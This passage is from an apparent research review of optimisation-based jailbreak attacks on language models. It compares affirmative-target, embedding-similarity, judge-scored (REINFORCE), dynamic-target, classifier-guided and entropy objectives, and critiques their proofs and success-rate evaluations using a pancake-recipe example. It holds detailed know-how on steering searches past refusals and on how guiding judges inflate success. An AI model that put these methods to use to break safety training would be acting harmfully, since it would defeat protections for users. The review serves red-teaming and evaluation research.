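Many embeddings separate topics better than they separate a statement from its negation. In one example, *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares a headline about polar bear DNA and obesity with its paraphrase and its negation. Human raters had scored the headline and paraphrase as almost equivalent, at 0.96 out of 1. Eight of nine embedding models placed the headline closer to its negation than to its paraphrase, and the ninth gave both pairs the same cosine similarity. One model's cosines were 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase.

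If an embedding rated refusals and paraphrases of the target opening like that, the similarity term would favour the wrong prompt. The average similarity would be 0.96 for prompt A, which mostly produces refusals, and 0.87 for prompt B, which mostly produces compliance. Giving the term more weight would only strengthen the preference for A.

But the headline was an unusually bad case. Cao also took a standard collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings and used a tool to write a simple negation of the first sentence in each pair. The table shows how often the first sentence was closer to its negation than to the other sentence in the pair, averaged across the embedding models.

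| Human rating of the sentence pair | Negation closer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 (dissimilar) | 99.27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 (roughly similar) | 51.57% |
| 0.8 to 1 (nearly equivalent) | about 23% |

Close paraphrases usually scored higher than the negation, while looser ones did so only about half the time. This matters for attacks because compliant openings can vary a lot. "Of course, here is a pancake recipe" is a close paraphrase of the target, but "Whisk flour, milk and eggs" is at best a loose one. A search also compares many candidate prompts, so even an occasional scoring error can decide which one it keeps.

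The absolute cosine values are unreliable too. One family of models in Cao's comparison gave even the most dissimilar pairs cosines between 0.6 and 1. With these models, a minimum cosine of 0.6 would exclude almost no pairs, and a weight that works for one embedding might be far too small for another.

The tool mostly made these negations by adding or removing a word such as "not". A refusal such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" also differs from an agreeing phrase in tone, and refusals often leave out the topic. Embeddings may therefore separate ordinary refusals from agreement better than they separate a headline from its negation. The risk of mistaking a refusal for agreement is greatest when the refusal repeats the request.

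Other work suggests that embeddings contain information about negation but plain cosine similarity captures it poorly. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) compared the embeddings of concepts with those of their negations in encoders that match text with images. Adding "not" changed the embedding by about 31% of its length, and in broadly the same direction for different concepts. Cao makes a similar assumption and gives more weight to the dimensions of an embedding that best separate paraphrases from negations. This improved negation awareness without retraining the models, but Cao recommends it only for tasks that depend on negation, since search and topic matching need the original weighting.

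The other remedy is to retrain the encoder. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) trained an encoder to move negated sentences away from correct paraphrases, so that its cosine similarity could score generated text. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) still describes negation as a problem for text encoders and trains them on contrasting examples written by a language model. A similarity term that uses such an encoder should handle refusals better, but it would still give the empty reply a perfect score.

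Direct evidence on sarcasm is harder to find. The closest evidence is on indirect speech, where the words also differ from what the speaker means. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024) tested embedding models that match what users say to what they want. For an intent such as ordering food, the models placed sentences that reject the intent closer to it than sentences that only imply it, such as "I am hungry". If the same holds for replies from a model under attack, a similarity term could score "I won't give you a pancake recipe" above "Whisk flour, milk and eggs", and a sarcastic "Oh sure, here is a pancake recipe" above both.

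### Targeting meaning with a judge instead of an embedding

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, also replace exact wording with meaning, but without cosine similarity. If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of all replies that carry the desired meaning, they define the goal as

$$\max_{x} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} P(y \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(y \mid x) > \delta \ \text{ for every } y \in \mathcal{Y}$$

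The sum is the same as in the ideal loss from the discussion of misspecified objectives. The new condition appears to require diversity, because every equivalent reply must have a probability above some minimum $\delta$.

Probabilities add up to at most one, however, so fewer than $1/\delta$ replies can meet the condition. A minimum of 1% allows at most 99 wordings, but a pancake recipe can be worded in endlessly many ways. Even for a finite set, a minimum low enough to be realistic barely limits how unevenly the probability is spread. With 100 equivalent replies and a minimum just under 0.01%, one reply could have 99% of the probability and the other 99 could share the rest, which gives about 1.1 effective replies.

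In practice, the search stops at the first prompt that produces a reply the HarmBench classifier accepts as harmful and as complying with the request, without checking the condition for every reply. Replies therefore count as having the "same meaning" if the classifier accepts them. For the pancake request, recipes for thin and thick pancakes would count as equivalent, and so might a faulty recipe, since HarmBench counts clear attempts. This accepted set is much wider than a set of paraphrases.

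### What the convergence theorem assumes

To justify searching for one reply instead of the whole set, Lian and colleagues present a theorem about coherent prompts. They measure coherence by perplexity, which is low for predictable text. If the prompt and a desired reply $y_1$ together have a low enough perplexity, then $y_1$ has a probability above some $\delta$. The theorem claims that any reply $y_2$ with the same meaning is then also reasonably likely:

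$$P(y_2 \mid x) > \frac{\delta}{D(y_1, y_2) + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and the theorem calls $D$ a distance between the two replies. If their lengths differ, it compares only as many tokens as the shorter one has. The proof defines this distance as

$$D(y_1, y_2) = \ln \frac{P(y_1 \mid x)}{P(y_2 \mid x)}$$

So $D$ measures how much less likely the second reply is than the first, not how much they differ in meaning. Rearranging the definition gives $P(y_2 \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\,e^{-D}$, which is true of any two replies, including a recipe and a refusal. To conclude that $y_2$ is likely, one has to assume that $D$ is small, which already means that $y_2$ is nearly as likely as $y_1$. Lian and colleagues "expect" $D$ to be small for replies with the same meaning, but they don't prove it. Under a rigid attack, $D$ isn't small. For example, if "Sure" has a probability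 of 0.97 and "Of course" has 0.01, then $D$ is about 4.6.

The last step of the proof adds an error. The derivation correctly reaches a bound of $\delta / e^{D+\epsilon}$. It then replaces the exponential with $1 + D + \epsilon$, which is accurate only when $D$ is near zero, and drops the 1, which makes sense only when $D$ is large. The table shows the result for $P(y_1 \mid x) = 0.30$ and $\delta = 0.10$, ignoring $\epsilon$.

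| True probability of $y_2$ | $D$ | Bound before the last step | Published bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.034 | 0.097 | 2.95 |
| 0.002 | 5.0 | 0.0007 | 0.020 |

In the first row, the published formula requires a probability above 2.95, which is impossible. In the second, it requires a probability ten times the true one. The earlier bound holds in both cases but gives no reason to think that equivalent replies are likely.

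The theorem also covers only the beginning of the longer reply. For the rest, the paper relies on the observation that a model that starts with a certain meaning tends to continue with it. In the *AdvPrefix* experiments, however, many replies that started by agreeing turned out to be empty or off-topic.

### Whether one target elicits its equivalents

The claim may still be true even though the proof is faulty. Lian and colleagues also report that prompts they optimised for one reply "reliably elicit semantically equivalent alternatives", and support this with six replies to a single request. The three replies they show for a target beginning with "Sure" began with "Certainly", and the three for a target beginning with "Certainly" began with "Sure". In two other examples, the model answered by continuing the attack text, without any word of agreement.

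Unlike the recitals that Beyer and colleagues found with GCG, these examples show that optimising for one phrase doesn't always make the model repeat it. But the paper doesn't report how often the equivalents occurred compared with the target, and the examples may be the clearest ones. The replies in each group of three also share their first word, so a prompt that always produces "Certainly" instead of "Sure" would fit the examples and still be rigid.

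Differences in method might explain the contrast with GCG. Lian and colleagues restrict the search to readable attack text, which may leave the model closer to its usual way of answering. They also stop once the judge accepts a reply, so the search doesn't keep raising the probability of one phrase. Either choice could preserve variety without any convergence of meanings.

### Success rates over 18 models

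The attack succeeded on an average of 89.41% of requests across 18 open models, and on every request for 11 of them. The next best method averaged 71.60%. But most of the 18 models date from 2023, and many comply without any attack. The table compares Lian and colleagues' results with those of plain requests and GCG for some of the models.

| Model | Plain request | GCG | Semantic Representation Attack |
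|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.50% | 46.25% | 30.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.67% | 15.67% | 45.00% |
| R2D2 7B | 24.50% | 10.50% | 42.00% |
| Vicuna 7B | 36.75% | 85.00% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | 84.50% | 90.25% | 100% |
| Average of all 18 | 43.36% | 69.79% | 89.41% |

Plain requests already succeeded 43% of the time on average, so the headline figure depends partly on which models Lian and colleagues chose. On the two Llama models, which refused almost every plain request, the attack succeeded less than half the time, and on Llama 2 it did worse than GCG. Its advantage on Llama 3.1 is still large, and the researchers report that a longer search raised success there to over 80%.

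The attack texts also transferred well to another model. With equal computing time, texts the search found on Vicuna 7B succeeded on 84.42% of requests to Vicuna 13B, compared with 2.88% for GCG. This fits the argument that exact targets tie a prompt to one model, but the texts' readable wording could also explain it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

The choice of judge probably inflates the success rates somewhat. The search stops when the HarmBench classifier approves a reply, and the evaluation follows HarmBench's protocol, so a reply that the classifier wrongly approves ends the search and counts as a success. Lian and colleagues defend the classifier by citing 93.19% agreement with human labels on HarmBench's own data. Agreement was lower on the replies that Zhu and colleagues labelled, especially those from Gemma-2.

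### The extension to models with narrow outputs

In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026) attribute the weak results on Llama 2 to its output distribution, which they describe as exceptionally narrow. Their improved version guides the search with a second model whose outputs are more varied. It raised average success across 26 open models from 84.43% to 99.71%, and success on Llama 2 7B from 30.33% to 100%.

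On this account, a model whose responses vary little is harder to attack, because few alternative wordings are likely enough for a search to find. Post-training, which narrows a model's outputs, would then offer slight protection, though an attacker can get around it by searching on another model. The evidence is hard to interpret because the improved version of the attack also changed how the search builds its text. On GPT-5, the attack succeeded 1.67% of the time without that second change and 18.67% with it.

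One of the successes that Lian and colleagues display raises the same problem as the sarcastic pancake reply. Asked for a false health claim, Llama 3.1 8B wrote an openly sarcastic text that mocks the claim while appearing to support it. A strict judge might call this unfaithful, since few readers would take it at face value. Judging whole replies for compliance, instead of measuring their distance from an agreeing phrase, therefore doesn't by itself settle whether a sarcastic reply counts as a success.

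Neither paper measures output diversity. Both report success rates and the perplexity of the attack text, a measure of how natural the prompt looks. The 2025 experiments used only the most probable reply to each prompt. To test the claim about equivalents, researchers could sample replies under both this attack and the exact-match loss, then compare the diversity of the successful ones.

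## Scoring whole replies instead of an opening

A search doesn't need a target phrase if a judge scores each whole reply. A reply containing only "Sure, here is a pancake recipe" then gets no credit, while a full recipe that starts with "Whisk flour, milk and eggs" gets full credit. Geisler and colleagues built an attack objective on this idea. In principle it is neither misspecified nor overconstrained, but its quality depends on how accurately the judge scores replies, and it doesn't reward varied replies.

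### The expected judge score

Let $R(y)$ be the judge's score for reply $y$, from 0 to 1. The objective is the average score over all the replies that the model might give to prompt $x$:

$$V(x) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

If the scores are well calibrated, $V(x)$ is the probability that the model answers the harmful request. In the earlier comparison of two pancake prompts, the model complied with prompt A 30% of the time, always with the target opening, and with prompt B 65% of the time, in several wordings. If every compliant opening leads to a recipe, $V$ is 0.30 for A and 0.65 for B. The search therefore keeps B, even though B did worse than A on the exact-match loss.

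Nobody can score every possible reply, so Geisler and colleagues estimate the gradient of $V$ from a handful of them. They use REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, in a version that compares each reply's score with the average score of the others. For $K$ sampled replies,

$$\nabla V(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, \nabla \ln P(y_i \mid x), \qquad w_i = R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j)$$

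A positive weight makes a reply more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely. The table shows the weights for four replies to the pancake request.

| Reply | Judge's score | Average of the others | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, I can't share pancake recipes." | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| A remark about pancakes as a breakfast food | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| "Sure, here is a pancake recipe", then a thin-pancake recipe | 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
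| "Whisk flour, milk and eggs", then a thick-pancake recipe | 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 |

The two recipes get the same weight even though they open differently, and the off-topic remark gets the same weight as the refusal. The exact-match loss would have treated the thick-pancake recipe like the refusal.

### The affirmative objective as a special case

If the judge gives a score of 1 to every reply that begins with the target opening $s^{\star}$ and 0 to all others, then $V(x)$ equals $p(s^{\star} \mid x)$, the probability that the affirmative objective maximises. The affirmative objective is therefore an expected score under a very crude judge.

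Geisler and colleagues make the connection through the gradient. If the only "sampled" reply is the target opening and its score is 1, the estimate becomes

$$\nabla \ln p(s^{\star} \mid x)$$

which is the gradient of the exact-match loss with its sign reversed. They call this a biased estimate of the gradient of $V$, because the target takes the place of replies that the model actually gives. Real sampling would produce the target only as often as the model writes it. If that happens once in ten thousand replies, the target's true contribution to the gradient is ten thousand times smaller than the affirmative objective makes it.

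The bias is useful at the start of an attack on a safety-trained model, when nearly every sampled reply is a refusal with a score near zero and unbiased sampling would give the search almost no guidance. Geisler and colleagues therefore keep the target opening as one of the replies in their estimate, along with a randomly sampled reply, the greedy reply and, once the model has produced one, a harmful reply from earlier in the search. Their working objective combines the affirmative objective and the expected judge score.

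### Consistent objectives

An objective is consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. Geisler and colleagues take the term from Tramèr and colleagues (2020), who wanted loss functions built "so that higher loss values result in strictly stronger attacks". If $J(x)$ is the value of the objective, with higher values better, and $S(x)$ is the strength of the attack, consistency requires

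$$J(x) > J(x') \implies S(x) > S(x')$$

The affirmative objective rewards making the target opening more probable, but this doesn't make an attack stronger if the model rarely goes on to answer. Geisler and colleagues point out that even a perfect search could then produce an unsuccessful attack. A tester who sees the attack fail can't tell whether the model is robust or the objective was wrong.

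The expected judge score is consistent by construction if an attack's strength means the probability that the judge accepts a reply. If the judge gives only 0 or 1, the score is also consistent with the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent samples, because $1-(1-V)^k$ rises with $V$. It isn't consistent with success on the greedy reply, which is a refusal under both prompt A and prompt B.

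Unlike $V$ itself, the estimate that the search uses does not distinguish total failure from total success, because every weight in the formula is zero whether the sampled replies are all refusals or all recipes. Geisler and colleagues add a small constant that makes the search move away from uniform failure and towards uniform success. They still describe the working loss as "not strictly consistent", though they find that it tracks the progress of an attack well. They claim consistency only "asymptotically", meaning as the number of samples grows.

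### Results on 200 HarmBench requests

Geisler and colleagues compared the two objectives on 200 HarmBench requests and five open models from 2023 and 2024. They used GCG and a second search method, Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), and scored one greedily decoded reply per request with the HarmBench judge.

| Model | GCG, affirmative | GCG, judged | PGD, affirmative | PGD, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
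| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The judged objective did better in all ten comparisons. The smallest gain, five percentage points for PGD on Llama 2, amounts to ten requests out of 200 and could be chance. Part of GCG's large gain on Llama 3 may reflect an unusually low baseline, since PGD reached 57% there with the affirmative objective alone.

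Judging whole replies also takes more computation. In one comparison, a GCG step with the judged objective took on average about nine times as much as an ordinary step. Geisler and colleagues therefore also compared the attacks by running time, which gave ordinary GCG many more steps. On Llama 3, the judged objective still succeeded more often at most running times, but success was measured by the same judge that guided the search.

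In a further experiment on Llama 3, Geisler and colleagues replaced HarmBench's target opening with one that the AdvPrefix method had fitted to the model. The experiment shows how much of the gain a better opening can produce without a judge in the search.

| Target opening | Exact-match loss | Judged objective |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's standard opening | 35% | 73% |
| Opening fitted to Llama 3 | 70% | 81% |

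With the fitted opening, the exact-match loss came within three points of the judged objective with the standard opening. Using the fitted opening with the judged objective improved the result further. So on this model, most of the improvement over the usual attack doesn't require scoring whole replies, although choosing a fitted opening also requires a judge before the search begins. The choice of opening mattered less with the judged objective, where the gap between the two openings was 8 points, compared with 35 for the exact-match loss.

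GCG uses its objective both to suggest changes to the attack text and to choose among them, and another comparison separates these two uses. When the judged objective was used to choose among random changes, the attack beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. The attack also worked well when the affirmative objective was used to suggest changes and the judged objective to choose among them, which surprised Geisler and colleagues. The affirmative objective therefore seems usable for suggesting changes but bad for choosing among them.

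### Why one random reply added nothing

Geisler and colleagues also tested which replies the search needs, by adding them one at a time on Llama 3.

| Replies in the estimate | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Target opening only | 35% |
| Plus a random reply | 36% |
| Plus a continuation of the target opening | 34% |
| Plus a harmful reply found earlier in the search | 56% |
| Plus the greedy reply | 73% |

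Sampling from the model should distinguish this objective from the affirmative one, but adding a random reply gave no clear gain. When the judge read only the first 128 tokens of each reply, success fell from 29% without the random reply to 22% with it.

The paper says its ablations use 50 of the 200 requests, but the first and last rows match the results for all 200, and neither 35% nor 73% is possible with 50 requests. The middle rows probably come from the smaller set. With 50 requests, one request is two percentage points, so the first three rows are indistinguishable. The jump to 73% is too large to be explained by this problem.

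The formula for the weights may explain why the random reply didn't help. If the random reply is a refusal, as it usually is early on, the estimate contains one reply with a high score and one with a score of zero. The search then raises the probability of the target opening and lowers that of the refusal. This is close to Zhou and colleagues' objective, which adds a penalty on refusals to the affirmative loss. The estimate doesn't direct the search toward any other way of answering until the model happens to produce one.

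Storing harmful replies lets the search exploit such a lucky sample. In one attack on Llama 3 that Geisler and colleagues traced, a randomly sampled reply was harmful at step 7, and the greedy reply became harmful at step 17. The exact-match loss on the target opening fell at first but rose once the greedy reply was harmful, so by the affirmative objective the attack was getting worse just after it had succeeded. This is a single run, but it shows that the search can settle on an answer very different from the attacker's phrase.

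It also shows a new way the search might become rigid. A stored harmful reply works much like a target, except that the model wrote it. The search raises the probability of that reply, and repeated success with it gives little reason to look for others.

### When the judge is both reward and examiner

In the GCG experiments, the same HarmBench judge guided the search and scored the final replies. A false positive from this judge therefore counts as progress during the search and as a success afterwards. Suppose one prompt produces real pancake recipes in 50% of replies and refusals in the rest. Another produces real recipes in 20% of replies and, in another 60%, parodies that the judge misclassifies as recipes. Their expected judge scores are 0.50 and 0.80, so the search ranks the second prompt higher even though it produces fewer real recipes.

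This matters especially for Gemma models because Zhu and colleagues found the HarmBench judge less reliable on Gemma-2's replies. The Gemma 1.1 models here are older and may differ. Geisler and colleagues reported no systematic problems in a random sample of successful attacks, but they didn't hand-label replies on a larger scale.

The PGD experiments offer a partial check because a smaller HarmBench judge, based on Mistral, guided the search, while the usual judge, based on Llama 2, scored the results. The table compares the two judges' verdicts on the first 128 tokens of each reply.

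| Model | Affirmative, Mistral judge | Affirmative, Llama judge | Judged objective, Mistral judge | Judged objective, Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 66% | 58% | 96% | 70% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 52% | 54% | 93% | 77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 19% | 26% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 55% | 60% | 48% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 84% | 80% | 97% | 90% |

Under the affirmative objective, the Mistral judge's success rates were on average 3 points higher than the Llama judge's. When the Mistral judge guided the search, the average gap grew to 12.6 points. The search was evidently optimizing for that judge's scores as well as for answers. On Llama 3, the Llama judge scored fewer replies as successes under the judged objective than under the affirmative one.

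Most of the improvement is real by the Llama judge's standard, though. With longer replies of up to 512 tokens, it rated the judged objective higher on every model, including Llama 3. Both judges come from the HarmBench project, so they may share mistakes that only human labels or an unrelated judge could reveal.

### An average objective tested on one reply

The objective covers the whole distribution of replies, but the evaluation covers only the model's greedy reply to one attack per request. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful greedy reply doesn't imply that other replies are harmful.

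The search also favours the greedy reply. Once that reply is harmful, GCG accepts only changes that keep it harmful, and it doesn't use the random reply to choose among candidates. This makes the search more stable and reduces the compute it needs, but ties it less closely to the average in the formula. In the ablation, adding the greedy reply produced the last increase, from 56% to 73%. The greedy reply is also the one scored in the test, and the gain might have been smaller if the test had scored sampled replies instead.

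The published rates therefore measure how often the attack controls the model's preferred reply. They don't measure the expected judge score that the attack is designed to maximise, or how varied the successful replies are.

### Why the best solution can still be one reply

Like the similarity term, the expected judge score permits diversity without rewarding it. It is equally high whether the model always gives one top-scoring reply or spreads its probability over a thousand of them. The set of accepted replies is larger, however, because it includes every reply that the judge scores highly, whatever the wording.

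Small differences between scores could still favour a single reply. But Geisler and colleagues found that the HarmBench judge's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so this effect is probably weak.

The route the search takes may narrow the replies more than the optimum does. If a search could adjust the model's score for each reply directly, the gradient for reply $i$ would be

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_i} = P(y_i \mid x)\,\big(R(y_i) - V(x)\big)$$

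where $z_i$ is the quantity that the model converts into the reply's probability. Suppose the model gives the thin-pancake recipe 20% of the time, the thick one 10% and a refusal 70%, and both recipes score 1. Then $V$ is 0.30. The gradient is 0.14 for the thin recipe and 0.07 for the thick one, so both become more likely, but the one that was already more common gains faster. Under the exact-match loss with the thin recipe as its target, the thick one would lose probability instead.

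A real attack changes only the prompt and can't adjust each reply separately, so this calculation shows at most a tendency. *Active Attacks* (2025) addresses the same limitation for programs that write attack prompts by treating their task as sampling broadly from successful prompts, not just maximising a reward. Geisler and colleagues don't do this for replies or report a diversity score, but they do give examples where the harmful answer differs from the target opening, including some where the model refuses in its first sentences and then answers. These examples show that replies don't have to follow the target, but ten samples from one of those prompts could still be nearly identical.

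### Targets from the model's own replies

Another approach keeps a target but chooses one that the model is already fairly likely to produce. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes targets from the model's own replies under attack and replaces them as those replies change. This is meant to avoid the problems of a fixed "Sure, here is", which a safety-trained model rarely produces and which contains little about the request.

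When all the attacks had the same limit on optimisation steps, this attack succeeded on an average of 98.8% of AdvBench requests across four open models, compared with 53.2% for the best of four earlier attacks. Without a limit, it succeeded on every request for all 40 open models tested, from Llama 2 to recent Qwen and Gemma models.

The perfect score is less informative than it looks because the attack continues until a reply passes, and a request counts as a success if the best reply in the run passes. GPT-4o both selects the targets and scores success. If each of 30 attempts had an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing, 79% of requests would eventually pass even if none of the replies were real answers. Xiu and colleagues checked some verdicts by hand and found them sound, but they give no error rate.

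The number of rounds an attack needed is more informative about the models. The median was below ten for 31 of the 40 models, so the attack succeeded quickly on most requests, but one request took 926 rounds. A test limited to fewer than 926 rounds would have recorded that model as safe on that request.

Xiu and colleagues also ran a version of the REINFORCE objective, which had an average success rate of 52.5% on the four models. On Llama 3 it reached 27%, below GCG's 42%, whereas Geisler and colleagues found the opposite order. This is weak evidence against the original method, because it is unclear how closely the rerun followed it. The text also reports a 100% success rate for *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* in this comparison, while the table lists 98.8%.

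Changing targets lets the search follow the model towards different wordings, but while a target is in use, the loss still rewards one exact sequence of words. The final replies could be as rigid as under the affirmative objective, though closer to the model's own style. Xiu and colleagues measured how well each reply compresses, which detects repetition within a reply, but they didn't measure variety among replies to the same request. Their measure helps to filter out replies that repeat "Here is a pancake recipe" over and over, but ten copies of one well-written recipe would pass.

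### Unsafety without a target text

NonTextual Target Attack, by Huang and colleagues, aims to remove the attacker's wording altogether. A safety classifier estimates how likely a reply is to be unsafe, and the attack tries to maximise that estimate whatever the reply says. In their notation, with $L(p)$ as the model's reply to prompt $p$ and $S$ as the classifier's score, the goal is

$$\max_{p} S(L(p))$$

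The formula assigns one reply to each prompt. It contains no average over possible replies, so variety among them can't affect its value.

Huang and colleagues report a success rate of 96.8% on 100 AdvBench requests, averaged over two judges and five open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3. They limited every attack to 100 optimisation steps, far fewer than several earlier attacks normally use. Under this cap, GCG averaged 26% and AdvPrefix 28%, but AdvPrefix reached 73.8% with its default settings. They ran four of the earlier attacks both ways, and their method's lead over the best of these four fell from 43 points under the cap to 23 points with default settings. High success in few steps is still an achievement, but the capped comparison mainly measures speed.

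GPTFuzzer, one of the two judges, also guided the attack. The HarmBench judge didn't, but its average was almost the same, at 96.4% compared with GPTFuzzer's 97.2%. Using three other safety classifiers as guides instead of GPTFuzzer also made little difference. The attack is therefore unlikely to be merely exploiting one classifier.

Stricter judges lowered the average success rate on Llama 3, however, from 96% with the two main judges to 67.3%. GPT-4o counted 82% of requests as successes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted 64% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. NonTextual Target Attack still led, but the best alternative, PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request, averaged 52.7%. Optimizing for unsafe text may produce text that sounds unsafe but is of little use.

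### What the diversity scores compare

Among the papers on judged objectives, only the one by Huang and colleagues reports diversity scores for replies under attack. The scores cover one model, Qwen3-8B. A higher score means more diverse replies on the two measures of distinct n-grams, but less diverse replies on Self-BLEU.

| Attack | Distinct n-grams | Averaged distinct n-grams | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
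| NonTextual Target Attack | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| AdvPrompter | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| AdvPrefix | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| COLD-Attack | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| GCG | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

NonTextual Target Attack scores best on all three measures, but the ranking of the other methods varies. AdvPrompter, which trains a model to write attack texts, comes second on averaged distinct n-grams and last on Self-BLEU.

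Huang and colleagues conclude that the replies are semantically diverse, but all three scores measure wording. Their evidence on meaning is a two-dimensional t-SNE map of reply embeddings, on which the replies from NonTextual Target Attack are more spread out. Because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than overall distances, that spread is not a reliable measure of diversity.

The paper doesn't state whether the scores compare replies to the same request. The rest of its evaluation suggests that they don't, since it tests 100 different requests and describes no repeated sampling of a finished prompt. If the scores pool one reply per request, they show that an answer about pancakes differs from an answer about waffles, but we can't tell from them whether the model would give the same pancake recipe ten times in a row.

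The comparison also depends on whether the pool includes failed attacks, which the paper doesn't state either. Under the 100-step cap, GCG succeeded on 14% or 27% of requests to this model, depending on the judge, and NonTextual Target Attack on 89% or 97%. If the pool included failures, most of GCG's replies would be failed ones, and stock refusals among them would lower its diversity score. GCG's failures also included meaningless repetition, which lowers the share of distinct n-grams even within a single reply.

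If the pools contain only replies from successful attacks, NonTextual Target Attack's lead is more impressive, because it would have several times as many replies as GCG, and larger sets tend to score as less diverse on these measures. The lead would still be in variety across requests, though. The affirmative objective makes replies to different requests alike partly because its target openings share a template, so dropping the template could produce this result without making the replies to any single request more varied.

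## The trade-off between reliable success and a wide range of outputs

A wider range of replies can make an attack stronger or weaker, depending on how many replies the attacker draws. Only the average chance of success matters when the attacker draws one reply per request. With fifty replies, an attack that has a small chance of working on every request can beat one that always works on some requests and fails on the rest.

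### How the number of replies changes the result

Let $\theta_i$ be the chance that a single reply to request $i$ succeeds. Over $N$ requests, the expected success rate with $k$ replies is

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-\theta_i)^k\right]$$

The formula assumes that the $k$ replies to a request succeed or fail independently, each with the same chance. This assumption is reasonable when a tester samples repeatedly from one finished prompt at fixed settings. It does not hold for greedy replies, because fifty copies of the same reply count as one attempt. It also does not hold when attackers change the prompt after each failure.

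| Attack | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always works on 40% of requests, never on the rest | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Works 5% of the time on every request | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Works 10% of the time on half the requests, never on the rest | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Always works on 5% of requests, never on the rest | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With one reply, the first attack is eight times as successful as the second. They are equally successful with ten replies, and with fifty the second is more than twice as successful. The last three attacks all score 0.05 with one reply, but their scores differ with more replies because extra replies help only on requests where success is possible but uncertain. For a given average chance of success, ASR@k is highest when every request has the same chance.

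Copies of one recipe count as much toward ASR@k as different recipes do, so the metric rises with variation in whether the model refuses or answers, not with variation among its answers.

Real requests differ in how easily an attack succeeds on them. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe these differences with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large $k$, this gives

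$$1 - \text{ASR@}k \approx C\,k^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is small if many requests have a chance of success close to zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$, halving the share of requests that never succeed takes four times as many replies. With $\alpha = 0.25$ it takes sixteen times as many. (The paper's text says at one point that risk grows fast when $\alpha$ is small, but its own formula gives the opposite.)

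Feng and colleagues also found a reversal like the one in the table. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters the spelling of a request did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write attack texts. The spelling attack was ahead by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model. An attempt here can involve a new prompt as well as a new reply, so the gain can't be attributed to varied replies alone.

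Small samples understate this growth. When Feng and colleagues extrapolated directly from the success rates observed in 100 attempts per request, they predicted 77.2% for the spelling attack at 1,000 attempts, about 15 points too low. That calculation treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as impossible, although its true chance of success might be one in 300. Their fitted curve came closer, predicting 89.4%.

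### An objective that rewards spread in the first token

Most attack objectives try to raise the average chance of success. Beyer and colleagues designed one for testers who draw many replies. It maximises the entropy of the first token, which in the form of a loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}(x) = \sum_{v \in S} p(v \mid x)\ln p(v \mid x)$$

$S$ is the set of allowed first tokens, excluding control tokens such as the end-of-reply token, and $p(v \mid x)$ is the probability of token $v$ within that set. The objective needs no target opening or judge. Extending it beyond the first token did not improve results and sometimes made the replies incoherent.

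The gradient shows why spreading probability can break a refusal. If $z_v$ is the model's score for token $v$ and $H$ is the current entropy, then

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v} = -p_v\,(\ln p_v + H)$$

This is negative when $p_v$ is greater than $e^{-H}$, which is one divided by the effective number of first tokens. The search therefore takes probability from any token with more than that share. In a pancake model that starts with "Sorry" 95% of the time, "Sorry" loses probability first. But if "Sure" later becomes dominant, the same rule lowers its probability too. An attack controls only the prompt, so it can't follow this gradient exactly, but the direction suggests the objective should help most at the start of a search and might hinder it later.

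The formula does not measure whether an attack succeeds. A prompt that made the model begin refusals with ten different words, equally often, would score 2.30 nats. A prompt that split the first token evenly between "Sure" and "Sorry" would score 0.69, so the search would select the first prompt, which produces only refusals. The objective can work only if models have few ways to begin a refusal and many ways to begin an answer. Zhou and colleagues' penalty on refusals relies on the same assumption.

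### Entropy against the affirmative objective

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG with each objective on 100 HarmBench requests. The table gives their results for two models without special defences against attacks.

| Model and number of search steps | ASR@1, affirmative | ASR@1, entropy | ASR@50, affirmative | ASR@50, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 5 steps | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
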